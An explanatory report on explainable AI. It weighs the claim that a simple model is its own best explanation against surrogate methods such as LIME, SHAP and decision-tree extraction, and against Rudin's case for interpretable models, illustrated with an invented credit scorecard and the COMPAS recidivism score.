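# Whether a simple model is its own best explanation, and what explanations of decision boundaries and of single instances convey

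## Where the claim comes from and the terms it uses

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. For example, a model might take in facts about a loan applicant and output an estimate of risk or a decision. Some models are one-line formulas, but others, such as deep neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, have so many parts that even experts cannot follow how they produce an output. Explainable AI is research on making such outputs understandable to the people who build the models, use them or are affected by their decisions. Researchers in the field have developed many methods but still disagree about what an explanation of a model should be.

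### The passage of 2017

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the input features. Its second section opens with three claims that are not equally well supported. The first is that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", because such a model represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. The second is that a complex model cannot be its own best explanation, because it is not easy to understand. The third is that a complex model therefore needs a simpler "explanation model", defined as "any interpretable approximation of the original model".

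A model represents itself perfectly by definition, since its output on any input is identical to itself. This is as true of a network with a billion parameters as of a three-term formula, so it doesn't distinguish simple models from complex ones. It does mean that a substitute for the model can at best match it. A year earlier, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, came close to this point when it said that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model.

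The argument depends mainly on simple models being easy to understand, which is a claim about readers. Lundberg and Lee define neither "simple" nor "easy to understand". They only give examples, contrasting linear models (which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results) with ensembles and deep networks. They came closest to a definition in their earlier workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016). They wrote that people have historically called a model interpretable if they could succinctly summarise its behaviour as a whole, and that a linear model has a single list of coefficients that holds for every case.

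Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight can be inspected. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes the same objection in terms of simulatability, the degree to which a person can work out a model's output by hand in reasonable time. A linear model with very many features is not simulatable. The same paper adds that heavily engineered features prevent people from making sense of each part separately. Most people would learn nothing, for example, from seeing a weight of 0.4 on the logarithm of a ratio of two moving averages. So a linear model is not necessarily simple in the sense that the argument needs. The terms have not become much more precise since then, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.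 In this report, an interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that the intended users can follow how it computes its output. This definition at least makes explicit that interpretability depends on the user.

The third claim, that complex models need a stand-in, follows only if one accepts giving up some accuracy for an explanation that people can understand. A complex model is an accurate explanation of itself but is too complex for people to understand. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) treat accuracy and understandability as separate tests for this reason. They warn that a detailed explanation may accurately reflect a system's processing but be of little use to some audiences, while a brief one may be clear but leave out much of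 the system. The claim also takes the use of a complex model as given. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects this premise for high-stakes decisions.

Still, engineers are now commonly advised to make this trade. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends that developers keep a simpler explanatory model beside the production model, compare the two models' predictions within a stated domain, decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable, and disclose the cases in which the simpler model is unreliable. Lundberg and Lee's definition includes none of these requirements. It allows "any interpretable approximation" and sets no minimum for how good the approximation must be.

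### A scorecard for the worked examples

A small invented credit scorecard will supply most of the numbers from here on. A lender computes

score = 2 × income + 1 × history − 6 × missed

where income is in tens of thousands of dollars (0 to 12), history is years of credit history (0 to 20) and missed is the number of missed payments (0 to 4). An applicant with a score of 15 or more passes, and the lender refuses everyone else.

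| | Income | History | Missed | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 6 | 1 | 10 | refuse |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 3 | −10 | refuse |
| Average applicant | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 21 | pass |
| Average applicant at the pass mark | 5.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 15 | pass |

Each applicant is an instance, or one input to the model, written as a list of feature values. Ana, for example, is (5, 6, 1). The score is the number the model computes for an instance, and the label is the class it assigns by comparing the score with the threshold. Ana's score is 2 × 5 + 6 − 6 × 1 = 10, and her label is "refuse".

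(Correction: the last sentence should read "Ana's score is 2 × 5 + 6 − 6 × 1 = 10, and her label is 'refuse'.")

The two averages are profiles rather than real people, since a person can't miss half a payment. The first is the mean over all applicants, and the second is the mean over those who score exactly 15. Because the formula is linear, the mean score of all applicants is also 21.

The decision boundary is the set of points at which the label changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) gives the canonical definition as a collection of surfaces that separate labels. The scorecard has one such surface, the flat plane on which

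2 × income + history − 6 × missed = 15.

Applicants with (5, 5, 0) and (8, 5, 1) both lie on the plane, so thirty thousand dollars more income offsets one missed payment. The step from the first to the second is (3, 0, 1), and multiplying it by the weights gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 − 6 × 1 = 0. Every step within the plane gives zero, so the weights (2, 1, −6) are by definition perpendicular to it. The weights therefore fix the plane's direction, which is the same for Ana, Ben and everyone else because the plane is flat. A curved boundary would have different directions in different places.

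Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, interpret the coefficients of a linear model as the direction of the smallest change that switches the label. This interpretation needs a sensible measure of distance. In this example, it treats ten thousand dollars, one year and one missed payment as steps of equal size, and it ignores limits on the values the features can take.

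### Surrogates, fidelity and what counts as near

A surrogate model, which Lundberg and Lee call the explanation model, is a simpler model trained to imitate another. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (2021), which concerns the European Central Bank, describes the usual method, which is to run the original model over the data and train the simple model on the labels it assigns. A surrogate for a lender's model therefore learns to predict that model's decisions, and may predict poorly who repays.

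Suppose someone imitates the scorecard with the rule "refuse anyone with one or more missed payments". The rule gives the right label for all four rows of the table, so its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs agree with the original's over a stated set of inputs, is 100% on those rows. A fifth applicant with (8, 12, 1) scores 22 and passes, but the rule refuses them, so including this applicant lowers fidelity to 80%. If half the applicants were like this one, fidelity would be 50%, with no change to the rule or the scorecard. More generally, *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that no single simplifying model stays faithful under every distribution of inputs, because its fidelity falls when more inputs come from the region where it errs.

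A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we know the region where it was measured. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation of a model f on a region A as a model that approximates f on A with little error and has low complexity, measured for instance by the number of rules or the depth of a tree. If A is the whole input space, the explanation is global and gives the full pass rule for every possible applicant. If A is a neighbourhood of one instance, the explanation is local and describes how the label behaves for applicants much like Ana. Local explanations are generally easier to get right. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that, for the same limit on complexity, the average local error is no greater than the global error.

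Two papers define the local decision boundary differently. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* defines it as the labelled points within a chosen distance of an instance. Within two units of Ana the label changes, since an applicant with her income and history and no missed payments scores 16 and passes. Within two units of Ben there are only refusals, and the highest score is about 2.8. *ABLE* (2025) instead defines it as the segment of the boundary nearest to the instance, which for Ben lies about four units away. Sampling around Ben and sampling around that segment therefore produce different applicants.

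This doesn't distort the direction they find on a flat plane, but it can on a curved boundary. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) plotted the linear boundaries that LIME produced and found that they did not follow the direction of the model's boundary nearby and sometimes approximated its global shape instead.

An explanation can match a model closely at one instance but poorly around it. In *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) explained one prediction of a random forest that classified people as frequent or infrequent users of caffeine. With four features kept, the SHAP explanation scored 0.949 out of 1 for matching the forest's output at that person and only 0.375 for matching it in the surrounding neighbourhood. LIME scored 0.78 and 0.762. The neighbourhood measure favours LIME, as they acknowledge, because LIME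 optimises for it. The gap between SHAP's two scores is still large enough to show that a claim that an explanation is "faithful" must specify whether it means at the instance or around it.

### Where the label changes, or why this applicant

Lundberg and Lee's passage begins with a whole model, but one paragraph later they turn to local methods, which explain the output for a single input. Later in the paper they derive SHAP values for linear models, even though these models should need no explanation besides themselves. In a user study they also gave people a simple rule for a sickness score: 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Although the participants had the complete rule, they still had to decide how to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms.

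The most likely reason is that "explanation" has two meanings here. It can mean a description of where the model's label changes, or an account of why one point received its output. For the scorecard, the equation of the plane is the first kind of explanation, and it is the same for Ana and Ben. The second kind differs between them because Ana gets ten points for income and six for history and loses six for a missed payment, while Ben gets six for income and two for history and loses eighteen.

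Vlassopoulos and colleagues hold that explanations of classifiers should depend only on the decision boundary. They argue that someone refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have cut the estimated probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would care what could have changed the bank's decision. Similarly, ten thousand dollars more income would raise the model's output for Ben from −10 to −8, and he would still be refused. They add that classifiers' probabilities are often badly calibrated, so they deserve little attention.

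The other meaning predates LIME and SHAP. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) uses the gradient of the class probability to identify which features led a model to its answer for an individual data point. The gradient measures how fast the probability changes at that point as each feature changes. This explains a score, whether or not the point is near a decision boundary. The mortgage argument is strong when the applicant receives only the label. It is weaker if the lender also uses the score to set interest rates, and it doesn't apply to a model with no threshold, such as the sickness rule.

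The answers to these questions differ across four views of explanation. The first is a literal reading of Lundberg and Lee's opening sentence, that an interpretable model is its own explanation, so a reader who has the scorecard needs nothing more. The second is that explaining a model means giving a simpler model of its decision boundary that is accurate over a stated region. The third is that an explanation concerns a single instance and must show why Ana scored 10 or what would have got her through. The fourth is that even a simple model leaves its decisions unexplained, because the formula does not show the smallest set of an applicant's feature values that is enough to determine the label.

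## The view that an interpretable model is its own explanation

Lundberg and Lee hold that a simple model explains itself, and they concluded that a complex model needs a simpler stand-in. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University agrees about simple models. But in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should avoid models that need a stand-in when a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail, parole or medical treatment. In her view, they should instead build a model that people can follow, so that the explanation is the calculation that produced the decision.

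She calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Garrett and Rudin (2024) still use the term in both senses in *The Right to a Glass Box*, an article on criminal justice. The difference matters below because her main argument is about complexity, while her best-known example is mostly about secrecy.

### The fidelity argument

Rudin's case against separate explanations has four premises and a conclusion:

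1. An explanation of a black box, as most researchers use the word, is a second model that imitates the first.
2. If the second model were completely faithful, it would equal the first, and nobody would need the first.
3. The second model is simple enough to understand, so the first would then have been interpretable all along.
4. The first model is a black box because it is too complicated to understand.
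5. Therefore the second model is wrong for at least some inputs.

The conclusion follows, but the argument rules out a perfect simple copy only for functions that have no simple form. A neural network with thousands of parameters could match the credit scorecard's output on every possible input. Nobody could read the network, yet the scorecard's three-term formula would explain its outputs perfectly. Rudin would reply that the network was interpretable after all. But then "interpretable" describes the function rather than how it is written, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters whether a short formula for it exists.

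The first premise also leaves out explanations that don't copy the model. For example, the statement "with no missed payments and an otherwise identical file, Ana would pass" is incomplete but entirely true of the lender's model. Anyone who can run the model on the changed file can check it, however complicated the model is.

Rudin also answers that an explanation can omit so much that it makes no sense. Her example is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. She shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A user learns which part of the image mattered but nothing about what the network did with it. This is a good objection to saliency maps, but it has less force against the statement about Ana, which gives a definite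 change and its result.

Rudin illustrates the practical danger with a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are then incorrect, so people can't trust the explanations, and she concludes that they can't trust the black box either. The 90% figure is less informative than this suggests, because it doesn't show where the mismatches fall. Suppose a lender's model refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants and a surrogate gives the same label as the model for 900 of the 1,000. The surrogate would pass a third of the refused applicants if all 100 mismatches were among them, but it would match every refusal if the mismatches were all among the 700 who passed. A refused applicant who knows only the 90% figure can't tell which is the case.

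The lender has both models, so it can compare their labels for each applicant, find the 100 mismatches and withhold the surrogate's explanation in those cases. People who receive the surrogate without access to the original model can't make this comparison, so they don't know which explanations are wrong. Even the lender can't tell by comparing labels whether the surrogate reached the other 900 for the same reasons as the original model.

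Her last step, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the black box, is the weakest. A lender could have tested its model against years of repayment records without explaining anything. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, by Zachary Lipton, points out that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, then accuracy is enough and interpretability serves no purpose. Lipton's own counterexample is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. People might trust its predictions and still doubt that it accounts for racial bias in the data, or for its own part in keeping some neighbourhoods over-policed. Neither an accuracy figure nor a faulty explanation resolves that doubt.

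### The COMPAS score and race

Rudin considers it a more important problem than the 10% that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly while using different features. Suppose that every applicant the scorecard refuses lives in one district and every applicant who passes lives elsewhere. The rule "refuse people from that district" then has 100% fidelity on these applicants, even though the scorecard doesn't use district. The two would disagree if an applicant moved into or out of the district and kept the same income, history and missed payments. Fidelity measured on real people can miss such disagreements, because features that go together in the population rarely vary separately.

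Her real example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the calculation secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked for racial bias. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, a model for the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether COMPAS had rated a person above "low" risk. The model was fitted to 6,172 defendants. With age, sex, prior offences and other factors held equal, the coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which ProPublica translated as being 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. In its news article, ProPublica claimed that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

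Rudin treats this regression as an explanation model for COMPAS and argues that ProPublica should not have assumed COMPAS uses the same features as the regression. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race could approximate a score that uses only age and criminal history.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the score to see whether this had happened. According to the company's documentation, the score falls with age and with age at first arrest and rises with everything else. So a person with no criminal history before the current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age. If age entered linearly, as documented, the lowest scores plotted against age would form a straight line, but the line bends. In the reconstruction, each year of age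 lowers the general risk score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that.

They then subtracted this age term and trained four kinds of model to predict what remained, with and without race as an input. The most accurate kind, boosted decision trees, had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. The other three improved by similarly small amounts. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

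That conclusion needs care, because these four models are surrogates too. A surrogate without race fits almost as well as one with race, which undermines an inference from "our model uses race" to "COMPAS uses race". But the models can't show what COMPAS does use. The data included none of the questionnaire's 12 items on work and education or its 10 on substance abuse, and all the models left much of the score unexplained. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify their hypotheses without the company's formula.

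Rudin's account of ProPublica is also not entirely fair. ProPublica reported that race is not one of the COMPAS questions, so it was not claiming that the formula contains race. Its regression also includes whether each defendant reoffended within two years, information that was not available when COMPAS scored them. That input makes sense in a test for disparities between groups but not in an imitation of the score. ProPublica's published table has separate terms for defendants under 25 and over 45, with those in between as the comparison group, so Rudin and colleagues are wrong to accuse it of entering age as a linear term.

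A modified form of the criticism still holds. In the reconstruction, the age term falls by about 0.82 between ages 25 and 45, but ProPublica's model treats everyone in that range as the same age. Black defendants in the data are disproportionately young, so the coefficient for race could have included some of the effect of age.

Rudin suggests that criminologists had already identified this flaw. But *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, lists five criticisms, and none of them is this flaw. The closest is that a difference in average scores between racial groups doesn't show that a test is biased. In their sample, police rearrested 52% of black and 39% of white defendants, so unbiased predictions of rearrest would also differ on average between the two groups.

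Northpointe later replied that the linear formula in its guide was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that age does enter the model nonlinearly, and objected that readers will take a published equation literally. The exchange strengthens Rudin's case in one respect, because a company's description of its model is also an explanation separate from the model itself, and this one seems to have misled readers about age.

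Rudin writes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be an interpretable model if Northpointe published it. A simple and perfectly faithful explanation of COMPAS therefore probably exists, and the company has it. The fidelity argument is about models too complicated to understand, so it does not apply to COMPAS. The example instead shows how little outsiders can infer about a model from a file of its outputs when they can't change one input at a time and watch the score.

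Rudin proposes calling approximations of a black box's predictions "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends", since they show how predictions relate to features without showing how the model computes them. These terms suit ProPublica's regression. "Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar records" is a summary, and it can be true and important whether or not the formula includes race or a substitute for it. The regression can't support an explanation such as "The score was high because the defendant is black". The terms fit less well when someone runs the model on altered inputs, as with Ana's missed payment, because that result concerns the model's behaviour rather than a pattern among past cases.

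### What people can read off a model

Rudin proposes that developers restrict the form of a model until people can use it directly. She discusses several such forms, and each lets a reader see something different.

A scoring system is a linear model with few terms and whole-number weights, so a person can add up the points by hand. Rudin gives a five-term example that estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. An algorithm called RiskSLIM selected both the terms and the points from data. A person aged 18 to 24 gets one point and a person aged 40 or over loses one, while the other terms add points for prior arrests. A table converts the total into a risk: 11.9% for −1, 26.9% for 0, 50% for 1 and 73.1% for 2. For people with no prior arrests, the estimate is therefore 50% at 22, 26.9% at 30 and 11.9% at 45. Rudin and colleagues argue that a judge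 needs to know how many points age and criminal history contribute to decide sensibly how much to adjust for information the model lacks, such as a defendant's progress in a drug treatment programme.

The reader of a decision tree follows a path of questions. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, show a small tree that predicts arrest within two years. The first question is whether the person has more than three prior crimes. If so, the tree predicts arrest. If not, the next question is about age, and the tree predicts no arrest for anyone aged 26 or over. The remaining questions, about the number of prior crimes and any juvenile record, apply only to younger people. A 30-year-old with one prior crime can see that the juvenile record played no part in the prediction. The path gives the conditions that led to the prediction, although some may be redundant.

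A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. The CORELS algorithm produced one from the Broward County data that, according to Rudin, is about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. A reader can see at once that sex matters only between 18 and 20, and that a 19-year-old man with a clean record is predicted to be arrested solely because of his age and sex, which many people would object to. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using the model, and in their 2020 rejoinder they argue that the benefit of seeing what it computes is that people can criticise it in this way.

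A generalized additive model replaces each fixed weight in a linear model with a curve, so b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … becomes g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, where each g is a function of a single feature. The reader looks up each value on its curve and adds the results. The reconstructed age term of COMPAS is one such curve. Because the terms only add, an extra year of age at 30 lowers the score by 0.056 whatever the person's criminal history. The reader can also tell that the model has no term combining age and criminal history, such as the number of crimes per year. If developers add terms for combinations of features, the reader can no longer read each curve separately.

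The credit scorecard is a scoring system, and four questions about Ana show how much someone can learn from the formula alone.

Her points of 10, 6 and −6 add up to a score of 10, which is 5 short of the pass mark.

She needed $25,000 more income, since an extra $20,000 would have added 4 points and left her at 14, which was not enough.

Her neighbourhood didn't enter the calculation, because the formula has no term for it. Incomes may well be lower there, which the formula doesn't show. But the formula does rule out the mistake that a surrogate built on districts would invite, which is to conclude that the original model used her neighbourhood.

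Having the model helps most if the missed payment is a clerical error, because she can then show that her correct score is 16 and she should have passed. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He found the error in his form but couldn't show that it had affected the score, because the scoring was secret. Rudin adds that such errors become more likely as the number of inputs grows. If people enter each of more than 130 items wrongly 1% of the time, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error. That overstates the effect on the risk scores, since equivant objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items are not predictors in them, and Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score depends on at most 26. If errors are independent and occur at the same rate, about 23% of people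 would still have at least one wrong entry among 26 inputs, compared with 3% for the scorecard's three.

All four answers are exact, and none needed a second model, but they explain only the lender's calculation. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and the weight of −6 is not evidence that a missed payment causes later default.

### Lipton's objection and the replies to it

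The scorecard is a favourable case because it has three terms and everyone knows what they mean. Lipton distinguishes three properties that people tend to conflate when they call a model transparent. Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person can work out its output by hand. Decomposability applies to the parts and means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure and means, for instance, that someone can prove it will settle on a single solution.

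A model can have one of these properties without another. A model with a single weight on a heavily engineered feature is easy to calculate, but few people could say what its input means. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review that adopts Lipton's terms, excludes such cases by counting a model as simulatable only if it is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton adds that weights can mislead even when the features are familiar. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The scorecard's weight on years of credit history could change in the same way if the lender added the applicant's age and refitted the model.

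Lipton's objection to linear models with very many features is part of a wider one, that no family of models is inherently interpretable. An unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could also be less transparent than a compact neural network. This is plausible, since a linear model with a thousand features has a thousand weights, while a network with three inputs and two hidden units (intermediate sums that the network transforms before combining them) has only eleven parameters. A person could compute its output by hand. Lipton also thinks that neural networks often have an advantage in decomposability, because they tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, while linear models may need heavily engineered features to match their accuracy.

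For trees, he separates the size of the model from the work needed for one prediction. A full tree with twenty questions on every path has about a million endpoints, too many for anyone to survey. Anyone could still follow one applicant through it in twenty steps. Such a tree could explain Ana's refusal to Ana, but a regulator couldn't learn from reading it how the lender treats applicants in general.

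The two sides disagree about algorithmic transparency. Northpointe complained that Rudin and colleagues confuse the complexity of a method with that of a model, and suggested that the search procedure behind CORELS is neither simple nor interpretable. Rudin and colleagues replied in 2020 that only the complexity of the finished model matters, whichever algorithm produced it. This seems right for the question of whether a model explains itself, since a reader can understand the three arrest rules without knowing how a computer found them. Lipton cares about the algorithm for a different reason. When a system retrains itself on new data, a guarantee about training gives some confidence in models that nobody has seen yet.

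The obvious reply to the thousand-feature model is that Rudin never called it interpretable. She defines an interpretable model as one with a constrained form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the domain. For tables of meaningful features the usual constraint is sparsity, meaning few terms or rules, because people can handle only about seven things at once. Her algorithms build the constraint into training. They search for the model that minimises

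share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where size is, for example, the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Recent practice is similar. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* doesn't count decision trees as simulatable in general, but limits their depth, and it also tests an algorithm that searches for provably minimal trees.

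This answers Lipton, but mostly by agreeing with him that interpretability depends on a model's size rather than its family. It also makes the view less informative. If a model counts as interpretable only when its intended users can follow it, then by definition they can follow an interpretable model. It remains open whether models that small are accurate enough and whether real users can in fact follow them. Rudin expects them to be accurate enough because many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

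The other reply is that the right constraint depends on the domain. Sparsity makes no sense for images, since no handful of pixels identifies a bird. Rudin points to networks with a prototype layer, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. One such network labels a photograph as a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows it was trained on, and the weighted similarities add up to the score for that species. She stresses that these comparisons are the network's actual computation, not a later reconstruction. That is true of the last step, but the layers of a deep network compute the similarities, and a viewer who sees that two heads count as similar doesn't learn why. The network is not simulatable by Lipton's standard. Rudin accepts that models range from fully transparent to lightly constrained, but Lundberg and Lee's claim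 was about simple models, so it doesn't cover networks like this one.

Rudin also allows for large models that give short explanations. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". One condition that a refused applicant meets is enough to explain her refusal, whatever else is in her file. This explanation is exact, but it is only a small part of the model. Approvals have no such short explanation, because someone has to check that the applicant meets none of the several hundred conditions. Rudin sets this problem aside by assuming that a lender has to justify only refusals.

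## The view that an explanation is a simpler model of the decision boundary

Rudin counts every disagreement between a surrogate and its model against the surrogate, but researchers who build surrogates accept some disagreement. In their view, explaining a model means providing a second model that people can read, which is good enough if its outputs stay close to those of the first over a stated region. The choice of region matters at least as much as the choice of simple model.

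### Copying the whole model

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. TREPAN queries the network by running it on inputs the algorithm selects, and grows the tree from the resulting labels. A tree grown from a fixed dataset soon runs short of cases because each split divides them into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this limit because the network can label as many new inputs as the algorithm needs.

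Training a surrogate on a fixed dataset takes a few lines of code. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a programmer fits a tree of depth three to a neural network's labels. Such a tree is easy to read because it checks at most three conditions for any case and has at most eight endpoints. But it can be a poor copy of even a simple model. For applicants with no missed payments, the credit scorecard's boundary is the sloping line 2 × income + history = 15. A tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate this line with steps, so it will mislabel some applicants close to the line.

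Fidelity has no single measure. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses the F1 score for models that choose between two labels and the mean squared error for models that output a number. The F1 score combines the share of the surrogate's positive labels that match the model's with the share of the model's positive labels that the surrogate reproduces. This is useful when one label is rare. If a lender's model refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves every applicant would agree with the model 95% of the time, but its F1 score for refusals would be zero. The paper also introduces an algorithm that estimates the distribution of the inputs, draws new inputs from it and labels them with the model. The algorithm's trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm, on every problem tried.

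All of these measures compare the surrogate with the model, not with real outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates reproduced the network's outputs closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A network's advantage over simpler models may come from a small part of its output, and a surrogate can miss that part and still score well. Such a surrogate would fairly summarize what the network usually does but leave out the reason for using it.

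An exact copy is sometimes possible. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that converts a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, into the smallest single tree with the same output on every input. But the resulting trees contain many regions that only reproduce quirks of the forest and don't help with classification. When Vidal and Schiffer pruned the trees on six datasets, the trees became much simpler and predicted just as well, although they were no longer exact copies. Rudin would question the need for the forest when a simpler tree predicts just as well.

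Exact copying is also computationally hard. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. According to the same survey, the search algorithms used to build optimal interpretable models can also build surrogates if given the black box's labels.

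### How LIME copies part of a model

LIME gives up on copying the whole model and fits a simple one near a single instance. It needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to run it. For a classifier that sorts messages by topic, the steps are as follows:

1. Describe the message as a list of words, with 1 for each word present and 0 for each word absent.
2. Make several thousand altered messages by deleting random sets of words.
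3. Run the classifier on each altered message and record the probability it gives for the topic.
4. Give each altered message a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Select a small number of words, K, and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from their presence, so that messages with larger weights count for more.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as choosing the model g, from a family G of simple models, that minimises

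L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and x is the instance. L measures the disagreement between f and g near x:

L = sum over altered instances z of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the 0-or-1 description of z, and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is its weight, where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. In LIME it is zero for a model with at most K features and infinite for a larger one. Rudin's algorithms also minimise an error plus a penalty for size, but they measure error against real outcomes, while LIME measures it against another model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the general form of this objective for surrogates, with a factor λ that sets how much fidelity a developer will give up for simplicity.

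σ determines what counts as near. By default, LIME's software sets it to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or about 1.3 for three features. With that setting, altered applicants one, two and four units from Ana, in the scorecard's units, would have weights of 0.55, 0.09 and 0.00008.

Ribeiro and colleagues show that a rough local copy of a classifier can be worthwhile because it can expose a problem that high accuracy hides. Their classifier separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity and was right on 94% of held-out messages. But the local copy that LIME built to explain one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

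Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models simple enough to check. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review of a book or DVD, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME finds the features a model uses, but weaker evidence about the decision boundary, because the test did not check whether the weights were right or where the label would change. They accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even near the instance. They suggest estimating how well the explanation fits the model on the altered instances and reporting this to the user.

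Whether LIME describes a boundary depends on which output it imitates. If the lender gives it the scorecard's score, the linear fit recovers the weights 2, 1 and −6 exactly for both Ana and Ben. But if the lender provides only labels and the sample stays within two units of Ben, every applicant in the sample is refused, so the best linear model predicts "refuse" everywhere and has a weight of zero on every feature. That model has perfect fidelity over the stated region, but Ben learns nothing from it about what would change the decision.

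### Sampling at the boundary instead of around the instance

For tables of numbers, LIME's software draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, rather than sampling close to the instance, and relies on the weights to make the result local. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that features with an effect across the whole dataset can then hide features that matter only near the instance.

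In one experiment, LIME explained three predictions of a random forest trained on 1,000 points in two interlocking half-moon shapes. LIME's three lines had similar slopes, although the slopes of the nearby boundaries differed. Fidelity was also worse close to the three points than over larger areas, the reverse of what a local method should achieve.

To fix this, their algorithm first finds the boundary by sampling in a growing sphere around the instance until it reaches a point with the other label. It then samples evenly from a second sphere centred on that point, labels the sample with the model and fits the linear surrogate there. The sample therefore contains both labels, which sampling around the instance can't guarantee. For Ben, the first sphere would have to grow to a radius of about four units.

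To compare the methods, Laugel and colleagues measured each surrogate's agreement with a random forest in a small sphere around the instance, with a radius of 5% of the distance from the instance to the farthest point in the dataset. The measure was the AUC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point with one label above a random point with the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also included a version of LIME with a smaller σ, tuned for each dataset. The averages over the test instances were:

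| Dataset | LIME | LIME with tuned σ | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
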